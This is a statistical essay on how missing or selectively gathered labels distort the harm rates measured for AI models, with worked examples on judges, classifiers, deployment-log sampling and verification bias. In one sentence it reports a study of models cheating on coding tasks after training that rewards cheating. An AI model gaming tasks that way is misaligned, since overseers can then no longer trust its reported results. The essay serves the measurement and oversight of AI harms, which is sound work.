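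I expect removing items with missing labels to distort measurements of a judge's accuracy more often than it distorts the harm rate of a balanced test set, because the judge is then tested only on items that people agree about, which are easier. In a parallel case from medicine, *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) scores a language model on radiology reports with and without those whose reference label was "missing". For variables with few or moderately many missing labels, accuracy without these reports stayed within 3% of the original figure. But the researchers also note that excluding them removes some of the harder boundary cases. If evaluators estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a test set without such cases, they will probably correct too little for its errors on real outputs.

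Dataset builders can instead give borderline items a label of their own. *Aegis2.0* (2025) has a "Needs Caution" label for this purpose. Users still have to decide what it means when they need a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 items has 5,200 labelled harmful, 3,500 labelled safe and 1,300 labelled "Needs Caution":

| Treatment of "Needs Caution" | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Count as safe | 52.0% |
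| Leave out | 59.8% |
| Count as harmful | 65.0% |

The 13-point range is uncomfortably wide, but users can at least see it. According to Rao and colleagues, the earlier Aegis project released two classifiers, one that treats "Needs Caution" as harmful and one that treats it as benign.

### Content that disappears before anyone labels it

Online content can disappear between collection and annotation. In MetaHarm, annotators could mark a video as "unavailable" if it was no longer on YouTube. The final dataset also applies this label to videos on which the labellers reached no majority. The paper lists only the harmful and harmless counts, but subtracting these from the total gives the number of videos with neither label.

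| Labelled by | Harmful | Harmless | Neither | Harmful share of all videos | Harmful share of labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15,115 | 3,303 | 1,004 | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 10,495 | 7,818 | 1,109 | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 12,668 | 4,390 | 2,364 | 65.2% | 74.3% |

Jo and Wojcieszak report harmful and harmless videos as shares of all 19,422 videos, and explain in a note that the two shares don't add up to 100%. But anyone who quotes "65.2% harmful" on its own in effect counts the 2,364 unlabelled videos as harmless.

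The choice of denominator also changes the difference between experts and crowdworkers. Experts seem to call 12.6 percentage points more of the videos harmful when all videos are counted, but the difference is 7.8 points among labelled videos. More than a third of the apparent difference in judgement comes from crowdworkers leaving more videos unlabelled.

Combining removed videos with disputed ones under a single code makes the missing labels harder to interpret. Removed videos are probably more harmful than the rest because YouTube removes some for breaking its rules, although uploaders also delete videos for ordinary reasons. Disputed videos are probably milder than the clearly harmful ones that dominate this dataset. An analyst could reason about each group if the counts were separate, but can only guess from the published total.

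Some of GPT-4-Turbo's labels are missing for another reason. Jo and Wojcieszak asked the model about each video three times and took the majority answer. If it refused too often or gave conflicting answers, they asked three more times. This still left 227 videos unresolved. They don't explain the other 882 of the model's 1,109 missing labels.

Some videos disappeared before the researchers could find them, so they are not among the 19,422 and their absence doesn't lower coverage. Jo and Wojcieszak acknowledge that their dataset may lack the videos with the clearest signs of harm, because YouTube had already removed them. To reduce this loss, they weighted their searches towards recent uploads, at a ratio of 7 to 3. The harm rate still describes only the videos that were still available at collection, and no method for handling missing labels can extend it to the others.

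Saving a copy of content when it is first found allows annotators to label it even if it is later removed. The MetaHarm project saved a thumbnail, still frames and text such as the title and transcript for its sampled videos. An annotator could label many of the removed videos from this material, though a few frames are a poor substitute for watching the video.

### Categories that nobody labelled

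Many datasets label several kinds of harm separately, so an item may have a label for violence but none for self-harm. To compute a single harm rate, an analyst has to turn these incomplete labels into one verdict per item.

OpenAI's public moderation test set from 2022 contains 1,680 texts with labels for eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. Markov and colleagues do not explain in their paper how the file records a category that nobody labelled for a given text. Later users have mostly treated every text as labelled for every category. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's safety classifier, describes each category as a binary flag. Rao and colleagues and the calibration study both count 522 harmful and 1,158 safe texts, which add up to all 1,680. If any text has a blank in one category and no positive label in the others, these counts almost certainly include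 it as safe. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, likewise combines its predictions for the separate harms into a single yes or no.

Other users keep the categories separate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) study when a moderation system should send a case to a human reviewer, and they treat each pairing of a text with a label as a separate test case. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* also gives results by category for the model it released in September 2024. With this approach, evaluators can leave a missing label out of its own category without counting the whole text as safe.

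Treating a missing label as "no" lowers the measured harm rate. The alternative of calling an item safe only if every category has a label can raise it. Suppose a dataset has two harm categories, and each label is missing 10% of the time, independently of the other label and of the content. Suppose also that 5% of items are actually harmful, each in exactly one category. An analyst calls an item harmful if it has any positive label, and safe only if both labels are present and negative.

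A harmful item gets its verdict whenever the one category that matters has a label, which happens 90% of the time. A safe item needs both labels, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The analyst therefore computes

complete-case rate = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.81) = 0.045 / 0.8145 = 5.5%

The category labels are missing completely at random (MCAR), but the overall verdicts are not, because it takes more labels to establish that an item is safe than that it is harmful. The problem grows with the number of categories. With eight, a safe item has all its labels only 43% of the time, and the complete-case harm rate is 9.9%, nearly double the true rate.

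| Rule for blanks | Two categories | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful on any positive, safe only if every label is present | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Every blank counts as negative | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Use only items with every label present | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last rule gives the right answer because it requires the same number of labels from harmful and safe items. However, it discards items known to be harmful, and with eight categories it discards more than half the data, so it is usually better to compute each category's rate separately. These rates add up to the overall rate if no item can be harmful in more than one category; otherwise, the sum counts some items more than once and is too high.

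All of this depends on the labels being missing by chance. If annotators skip a category because they find the text hard to judge or unpleasant to read, even the last rule gives a biased rate.

### Training a classifier on partly labelled data

Missing labels in training data affect the measured harm rate through the classifier trained on that data. Often only some of the harmful items are labelled as harmful, and the rest of the dataset is treated as safe. Elkan and Noto analysed this situation in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008).

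Let y = 1 if an item is harmful, s = 1 if it has a harmful label, and x be its features. Only harmful items can get the label, so

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

Elkan and Noto assume that every harmful item has the same chance, c, of being labelled, however blatant or subtle the harm is. A classifier trained to tell labelled items from all others then estimates the probability that an item is labelled, which is c times the true probability that it is harmful.

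Suppose 4% of a corpus of 10,000 items are harmful and c is 0.6. Then 240 of the 400 harmful items have a label, and the other 160 are treated as safe. The classifier's average prediction is 2.4% instead of 4%. It still ranks items in the right order because it multiplies every probability of harm by 0.6, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 catches only items whose true probability of harm is above 83%. A developer who uses the classifier as a judge will miss many harmful outputs, even with complete coverage.

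If c is known, dividing each prediction by it removes the bias. Elkan and Noto suggest estimating c by averaging the classifier's predictions on labelled harmful items that it didn't see in training. If those items are unmistakably harmful, their true probability of harm is 1 and the average prediction is c. The estimate goes wrong in two foreseeable ways:

- Some labelled items may be ambiguous. If their true probability of harm averages 0.8, the estimate of c comes out as 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The corrected harm rate is then 2.4% / 0.48 = 5%, which is too high.
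- Annotators may find blatant harm more easily than subtle harm. Suppose half of the harmful items are blatant and 90% of those have a label, while only 30% of the subtle ones do. Three quarters of the labelled items are then blatant, and the estimate of c is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The corrected rate is 3.2%, which is too low.

Unequal labelling of blatant and subtle harm seems the more realistic worry for safety data, because filters and hurried reviewers are likely to mark mainly the obvious items. Dividing by a single c can't correct the predictions on subtle items either, since the classifier was trained on data that mostly presented them as safe.

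LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images that the non-profit LAION released in 2021, is an early large-scale example of ambiguous safety tags. Its metadata includes an automatic tag for each image, such as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" (not safe for work). Developers who removed only "NSFW" images treated "UNSURE" images as safe, and those who kept only "UNLIKELY" images treated "UNSURE" images as harmful. Even the "UNLIKELY" tag is a software estimate about one broad kind of content, so it doesn't mean that a person checked the image and found it safe.

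Social media platforms produce the same kind of data. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a moderation benchmark for which researchers collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million moderation labels from Bluesky between March and December 2025. A post without a label could be harmless, or the platform could have missed it. For safe examples, the researchers therefore used 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities, where they expected harm to be rare. This makes the safe labels more trustworthy, but organisations write differently from most users, so a classifier that rarely flags their posts may still flag many harmless jokes from ordinary users.

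WildGuardTrain, the training set that accompanies WildGuardTest, includes 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from real conversations, with labels based on OpenAI's moderation API. On WildGuardTest, that API had an F1 score of 12.1% for harmful prompts. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a tool finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) Given the number of harmful prompts in the test set, this score means the API missed at least four fifths of them. The API may do better on real conversations, because the test prompts are synthetic and nearly half are deliberate attempts to get around safety rules, but its failure to flag a prompt is still weak evidence that the prompt is benign.

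Default labels can carry labelling errors into later datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose developers used WildGuardTrain but also needed a harm category for each item. They asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of 14 categories for items already labelled unsafe, and gave items labelled safe the category "BENIGN" without a check. This saves money, and the category is correct whenever the original safe label is. The developers describe the original labels as human-annotated, but Rao and colleagues say they used GPT-4 for much of the labelling and had people audit a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% of the labels for prompt harm and 82% of those for response harm. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled both a prompt and its response safe, the item was also labelled "BENIGN" by default.

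Deleting incomplete items avoids false safe labels but can introduce the selection problems described above. *SentGuard* (2026) removed examples with missing fields, invalid category names or inconsistent final verdicts from the training data for its filter, which checks a response sentence by sentence as a model writes it. Missing fields may be formatting accidents, but inconsistent verdicts are more likely on responses that are hard to judge.

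WildGuardTrain marks missing labels explicitly. Of its 86,759 items, 48,783 are prompts without a response, so more than half have no label for response harm. The researchers recorded "N/A" for these items and trained their classifier to give the same output when there is no response to assess. If they had recorded "no" instead, they would have trained the classifier on tens of thousands of labels that marked nonexistent responses as safe.

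## Deployment logs in which only some conversations are scored

A publicly deployed model's log can grow by millions of conversations a day, and people or model judges score only a small fraction of them. Scoring 1% of a deployment log can be a lot, whereas even 90% coverage is poor for an evaluation run. We can infer very little from the harm rate among the scored conversations until we know how they were chosen. Usually a risk classifier picks them or users report them, and privacy rules may have already removed whole groups of customers from the log.

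Suppose Model A's 10,000 responses are one day's log and, as in the earlier calculation, 380 of them are harmful, so the true rate is 3.8%. Suppose also that 80 of the 8,000 low-risk responses (1%) and 300 of the 2,000 high-risk responses (15%) are harmful.

### A classifier picks what reviewers see

Suppose a lightweight classifier reads the whole log and sends the 500 highest-scoring responses to reviewers, who find 190 harmful. The complete-case rate is 38%, ten times the true rate of 3.8%, because the classifier chose those responses for looking harmful. Fail-open accounting divides the 190 by all 10,000 responses and gives 1.9%, half the true rate, because the classifier missed the other 190 harmful responses.

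Both figures also depend on the cut-off, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If the developer lowers the cut-off so that reviewers see 1,000 responses and find 250 harmful ones, the first figure falls from 38% to 25% and the second rises from 1.9% to 2.5%.

Screening conversations before scoring them does less damage when researchers measure how many harmful ones the screen discards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the rest. The researchers tested the screen and found that it kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate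 or severe problem.

The published rates appear to count the discarded conversations as harmless, so the true rates should be about 1.1 times as high. Correcting this small error would raise the rate for severe distortion of beliefs from 0.076% to about 0.084%, or less if the screen rarely discards severe cases. The same screen also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that a model shouldn't empower such users. That choice limits the population being measured, so the rates don't cover deliberate misuse.

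### Users report what bothers them

People are more likely to report a conversation that went badly, so the harm rate among reported conversations is normally too high. If users reported 2% of Model A's harmful responses and 0.1% of its safe ones, reviewers would get about 8 harmful and 10 safe responses, and the complete-case rate would be 44%.

Some harms please the user, though. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where some people don't report content they went looking for. The measured prevalence of violating content there correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.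 If users reported harmful responses only half as often as safe ones, Model A's complete-case rate would be too low, at about 1.9%.

Changes in which conversations users rate can also produce a trend. Sharma and colleagues studied late 2024 to late 2025 using rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers warn that feedback data may over-represent problematic conversations. One of several possible explanations they give for the rise is that better models make fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, which would increase the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion.

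Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are distorting and the other 95 are about other things, mostly ordinary mistakes. If those 95 fall to 45, the distorting share doubles to 10%, although the number of distorting conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues also found a rise within the high-risk topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase, but a change in who leaves feedback still could.

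### Privacy and retention rules remove whole groups

Some conversations never reach a log that the developer's staff can read. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says another option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, apart from images and files in rare cases.

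In August 2026 OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related conversations and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI can count the alerts, but unless the customer chooses to share the content, its staff can't read flagged conversations to find false alarms or unflagged ones to find missed misuse. When a harm is rare, most alerts could be false, so the alert count is a poor estimate of the harm rate.

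Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company says it needs this because some attacks span several requests and can't be detected one request at a time. Retention doesn't label the data for safety, but it gives Anthropic 30 days to draw a sample.

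Whether these exclusions bias the measured rate up or down depends on the harm. Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development. If business traffic is mostly technical, the rate in consumer conversations overstates the rate for all traffic. For cyberattacks, the consumer rate could plausibly be too low, since an API suits automated work. Suppose the rules exclude 40% of traffic and the measured rate in the rest is 1%. The rate for all traffic is 0.68% if 0.2% of the excluded conversations are harmful, and 1.8% if 3% of them are.

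### What developers say they leave out

Developers have been fairly open about these exclusions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehave, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their main estimates cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The estimates exclude Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The researchers also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process. They say the estimates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic.

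The sampling is sound for eligible conversations, because every eligible user message had the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts for a new model against its measured behaviour after release, which few developers do in public. But they filtered the traffic after release in the same way, so even a perfect forecast would provide no information about the excluded conversations. People who plan to misuse a model may well prefer a temporary chat or turn off data sharing, in which case the eligible conversations are less harmful than the traffic as a whole.

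Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes samples that the company analysed for three outside research groups, with about 250,000 conversations for each group. No conversations came from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic train on their data. The earlier paper on the same analysis tool, *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, also excluded business customers.

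Two further steps limit what the outside groups could learn about harm. The tool drops any cluster of conversations below a minimum size, which is most likely to remove rare harms. Anthropic also redacted or removed clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations, including descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Harm can be overcounted too. Anthropic warns that a judge asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, so researchers should let it answer that nothing is wrong.

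Test results can't replace the missing scores for deployment conversations. OpenAI, in its notes on the voice model GPT-Live, reports scores on prompts that concentrate on its models' weak points, and says these scores don't indicate how safe the models are across all production traffic.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017 as the selective labels problem, using the bail example from the first section, in which a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that people want to improve. For a deployment log, that process is the classifier and its cut-off.

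Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so their outcomes can be observed. Chen and colleagues later treated the assignment as an instrumental variable, a source of variation, unrelated to the outcome, in who gets a label. They found that exact answers need strong assumptions even then, and derived bounds for when those assumptions fail. A developer could copy the design by assigning conversations at random to a strict or a lenient review cut-off. Conversations that score between the two cut-offs would get labels in only one group.

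Nothing below the lower cut-off would get a label in either group, which breaks the requirement from the first section that every kind of output have some chance of being scored. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps are typical of selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. They suggest recording the experts' prediction as the label where the experts nearly always agree. For a log, this would mean counting every low-scoring conversation as safe, which is risky when harm is rare. In the example above, the classifier was right about 98% of the 9,500 responses it didn't send to review, but missed half of all the harmful responses.

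Medicine has a longer history with the problem, under the name verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for diagnostic tests whose results influence who gets the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
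|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. These figures overstate the scan's sensitivity and understate its specificity, because most people with normal scans never had a biopsy.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the correction, which applies the proportion of verified patients with cancer to unverified patients with the same test result. By this estimate, two thirds of the patients with abnormal scans have cancer, or about 67 patients, as do one eighth of those with normal scans, or 50 patients. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%. The share of patients with cancer, the equivalent of a harm rate, falls from 48% among those who had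 a biopsy to 23% overall.

Each of the five cancers found in patients with normal scans now represents ten patients. If the biopsies had found four or six, the sensitivity would have been about 63% or 53%, so such corrections are unreliable when they rest on few missed cases. The method also assumes that the 40 patients with normal scans who had a biopsy were like the 360 who didn't. If doctors ordered those biopsies because of other symptoms, the corrected cancer rate is too high.

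In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show that this assumption can fail badly. They trained three models to predict from a heart trace which patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, for whom the outcome was serious heart events within 30 days, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

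The paper's explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking trace only when something else worries them, so among tested patients a normal trace can be associated with disease. In the paper's simulations, weighting by the true chance of being tested, which depended partly on information the model never saw, prevented this reversal, but weighting by the trace alone did not.

A log that mixes classifier flags with user reports could also inflate harm estimates. Reviewers would see low-scoring conversations only when a user complained, so a large share of the ones they reviewed would be harmful. An analyst who applied that share to all low-scoring conversations would greatly overestimate their harm rate.

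### What selection does to a classifier's measured accuracy

Scoring only selected conversations also distorts measurements of the risk classifier's accuracy. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 cases and a model that gave the exact probability of a positive outcome for each one. They then hid some of the labels in five different ways and measured the model's performance on the cases that were still labeled, including its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct.

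| Labels that remain | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Random selection only made the estimates less precise, while favouring easy cases or hard ones (those near the model's decision boundary) changed every measure in the table. When selection depended on the label, the AUROC stayed at 0.84 but the model's probabilities looked wrong. For example, with half of the positives missing, the model seemed to overstate the risk.

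About half of the simulated cases were positive. Selecting hard or easy cases changed AUROC but would have left the harm rate near one half, because the selection was symmetric around the boundary. Dropping half of the positives would have lowered the harm rate to about a third without changing AUROC, so a stable AUROC is not evidence that a harm rate is unbiased.

Corbin and colleagues then studied three models that predict hospital laboratory results and advise doctors not to order a test when its result is nearly certain. If doctors follow the advice, the easy cases disappear from the data. In simulated deployments, the AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to scrap a working model. They corrected for this by withholding a small share of alerts at random, say 5%, and giving each of those cases a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. The weighted estimates matched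 the true performance.

The same remedy would correct the count from the classifier-led review of Model A. Reviewers would read a random 5% of the 9,500 responses below the cut-off, or 475, and could expect to find nine or ten harmful ones. Each would count as 20, because they read one in 20 of these responses. This would add about 190 to the 190 already found, giving the correct total of about 380.

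### Sampling with known chances

Pinterest's system extends this idea to the whole log by giving every viewed item a known chance of selection. A language model then labels the items drawn. Dobi and colleagues use the system to measure prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to policy-violating content. It has run daily for over a year, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day in typical configurations.

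Each item j has a number of views C and a risk score s from Pinterest's safety models. With the settings that the company uses in production, its weight is

w = C × (s + ε)

and its chance of selection on any one draw, p, is w divided by the sum of all the weights. An item with a missing score, such as a new post, gets the day's median score. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every viewed item drawable even if its score is close to zero. The score affects nothing else. In particular, a high score never counts as a violation.

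Let Y be 1 if the judge finds a violation and 0 if not. The estimate adds up all the draws, each weighted by one over its chance of selection:

estimated rate = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

For a harm rate over conversations, each conversation counts once, so C = 1. Suppose Model A's high-risk responses get a weight of 4 and its low-risk ones a weight of 1. The weights add up to 16,000. With 1,000 draws (and replacement after each draw), the expected result is:

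| Prompts | Responses | Chance per draw | Draws | Harmful draws | Responses each draw represents | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 500 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 500 | 75 | 4 | 300 |

The raw sample has a harm rate of 8%, but the weighted estimate is 380 out of 10,000, or 3.8%. Its standard error is about 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for 1,000 draws with equal chances. It would take nearly 1,500 equal-chance draws to get the same precision. The gain in precision is larger when harms are rarer and scores are better. In three policy areas at Pinterest, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

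A filled-in score can't bias this estimate, because p in the formula is the sampling probability the system actually used, even if the score was inaccurate. Suppose 100 of Model A's high-risk responses, 15 of them harmful, have no score and get the median weight of 1 instead of their proper weight of 4. With a weight of 4, the sample would include about four harmful draws from this group, each representing 4 responses. With a weight of 1, it includes about one, representing nearly 16. Both weights give an estimate of 15 harmful responses on average, but the lower weight roughly doubles the standard deviation, from 8 to 15. Filling in a missing safety label is much riskier, because the label goes directly into Y.

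Dobi and colleagues tested the same point by simulation, making the risk scores progressively less informative. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate in relative terms, while the confidence interval became 27% wider under moderate deterioration and 63% wider under severe deterioration. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring draws with very large weights dominated the result.

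The method depends on knowing each conversation's chance of selection. Analysts of an old log often have to estimate that chance, so they must again make assumptions about why conversations went unscored. The method also requires a label for every item drawn. Random selection removes the bias from choosing what to score, but bias returns if the judge leaves the worst responses unscored. If Model A's judge leaves the same kinds of responses unscored as in the original evaluation and the analyst drops them, the weighted estimate is again 2.0%.

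### Judge errors when harm is rare

The calculations so far depend on every verdict being correct, which is a risky assumption in deployment logs, where the harm may be very rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items violate a policy, a prevalence of 0.1%. A judge that catches 90% of violations finds 90 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless items, it adds about 100 false alarms. The measured prevalence is then about 0.19%, nearly double the true one, and more than half of the flagged items are harmless.

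Dobi and colleagues point out that missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the share of violations the judge misses, which is 10% in this case. The relative error from false positives has no such limit, because their number stays almost the same as the true rate falls. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

The correction for judge errors from the first section is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. With r for the share of violations that the judge catches and f for its false positive rate, it reads

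true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In this example, the correction gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. But it requires a very good estimate of f, the false-alarm rate. If experts check 10,000 harmless items, they should find about 10 false alarms, but by chance they could find 5 or 16. The corrected prevalence would then be 0.16% or 0.03%. For rare harms, most of the checking budget therefore has to go on harmless items, which is how Pinterest allocates it.

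Because of this added noise, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when checks against human labels show a bias large enough to be mistaken for a real change. The items used in these checks must come from the same random sample and carry the same weights. If the judge makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, a convenient test set of ordinary posts gives the wrong r and f for the views that the estimate covers.

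For Model A, at a true rate of 3.8%, the same judge would report about 3.5%, because its missed violations would outnumber its false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 1%.

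## Finding out why outputs are unscored

At the end of Model A's evaluation, 1,000 of its 10,000 responses have no score, and the error in the 2.0% complete-case rate depends on what those responses contain. Reason codes record which step failed, but not whether the failures were related to harm. To find that out, evaluators can tabulate the gaps, test whether they are evenly distributed, rerun the failures, and then score a random sample of those still missing. The early steps take little effort and can show that the gaps aren't random, but only the last step measures how harmful the missing outputs are.

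### Tabulating the gaps

The first table should give the share of outputs without a score, split by prompt category, response length, language, tested model and judge. For Model A, 10% of all responses have no score, but the share is 2.5% for low-risk responses and 40% for high-risk ones.

If the evaluation compares experimental conditions, the table needs those too. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), three models recommended New York apartments to users whose requests were identical except for an identity cue, such as a name or a housing voucher. The parser could not read 209 of 6,840 replies (3.1%). For the model that received most of the calls, the unreadable share was similar under all three system designs (3.2% to 3.5%), but it was 4.7% for requests without an identity cue and 2.4% for requests with one of the two names. The overall rate doesn't show this difference,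 which mattered most because the study was about the effect of the cue.

Coverage can also change between versions of the same model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured how often models cheat on coding tasks before and after training that rewards cheating. In one test, the models with a trained character gave usable answers on 81–82% of tasks before the training that rewards cheating and on at least 91% after it, so the before and after cheating rates cover somewhat different tasks.

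Splitting the missing scores by two features at once can narrow down the cause. In the dental study, 25 of the 54 scores missing from the judge Qwen3.8-27B were for instruction following. DeShong and colleagues report that 19 of those 25 were on responses from the Qwen student model, which wrote half of all the responses, so an even split would have given 12 or 13. The numbers are small, but the difference is a reason to check how this judge handles that model's text.

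Evaluators can find out why a response is unscored only if they kept the judge's raw output. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) excludes 30 of 210 responses because the judge's output did not parse into the expected ten verdicts. The released data don't include those outputs, so outsiders can't tell whether truncation, formatting or refusal caused the failures.

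### Testing whether the gaps fall evenly

Some difference between groups will appear by chance, and a chi-squared test shows whether chance is a plausible explanation. If Model A's 1,000 gaps had nothing to do with prompt category, about 800 would fall on low-risk responses and 200 on high-risk ones. The actual counts are the reverse. The test takes the squared difference between the actual and expected count in each cell, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

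600²/800 + 600²/200 + 600²/7,200 + 600²/1,800 = 2,500

The last two terms are for the scored responses. With two groups (one degree of freedom), chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so we can reject MCAR for Model A.

In the apartment study, the same test on the four identity conditions gave a statistic of 12.26 with three degrees of freedom (p = 0.007). That p-value is approximate because the test treats all 5,400 calls as independent, but they came from 150 scenarios. For its main outcomes, the study shuffled the condition labels within each scenario 10,000 times. Evaluators could test their gaps the same way.

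Prompt category, length and language usually overlap, so testing each one separately can't show which matters. A logistic regression can help separate their effects by using all the features together to predict whether an output is unscored. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models know their own abilities, tests separately whether missing results are related to each of several features, including model, domain, difficulty and response length, and then fits logistic models. Parse failures affected 5% of the results in one experiment and API failures affected 28% in another, and the diagnostics suggested that the results were not missing completely at random (MCAR).

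Researchers sometimes assume MCAR when they could easily test for it. In one simulation, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) classes safety refusals, slow connections and exceeded rate limits as external failures and treats the resulting gaps as MCAR. That is reasonable for connections and rate limits but not for refusals, which are reactions to the content.

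### AMEL as a model of practice

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) carried out most of these checks and published them in a short appendix that other evaluators could copy. The study tested whether a judge model's verdict on an item shifts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models judged 63 items from code review, content moderation and nutrition, each on its own and after 5 to 50 earlier turns. Of 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) could not be parsed as yes or no.

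| Earlier verdicts in the conversation | Unparsed replies |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 9.71% |
| Mostly "no" | 6.29% |
| Mostly "yes" | 7.38% |
| Half and half | 6.96% |

The chi-squared statistic is 96.58 with three degrees of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8. The high baseline figure is a problem because the study measures every shift against the baseline.

Two models accounted for about two thirds of the missing scores. Qwen3 30B had 2,246 unparsed replies (28.4% of its total) and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,822 (22.3%), while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 4 out of 8,190. Both Qwen and Claude tended to write conditional answers that began with something like "This depends on".

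Temkit then repeated the main analysis without Opus, and the average shift stayed at −0.17 standard deviations. This is reassuring about Opus, but the check still included Qwen3 30B, which had more gaps. The appendix also describes Opus's gaps as roughly MAR because their share didn't differ significantly between conditions. I don't think this is enough, because a judge is most likely to answer "This depends on" when an item is borderline. In the study, the shift was about twice as large on items where the model was uncertain (−0.36, compared with −0.15), so the missing replies may well come from the items with the largest shifts.

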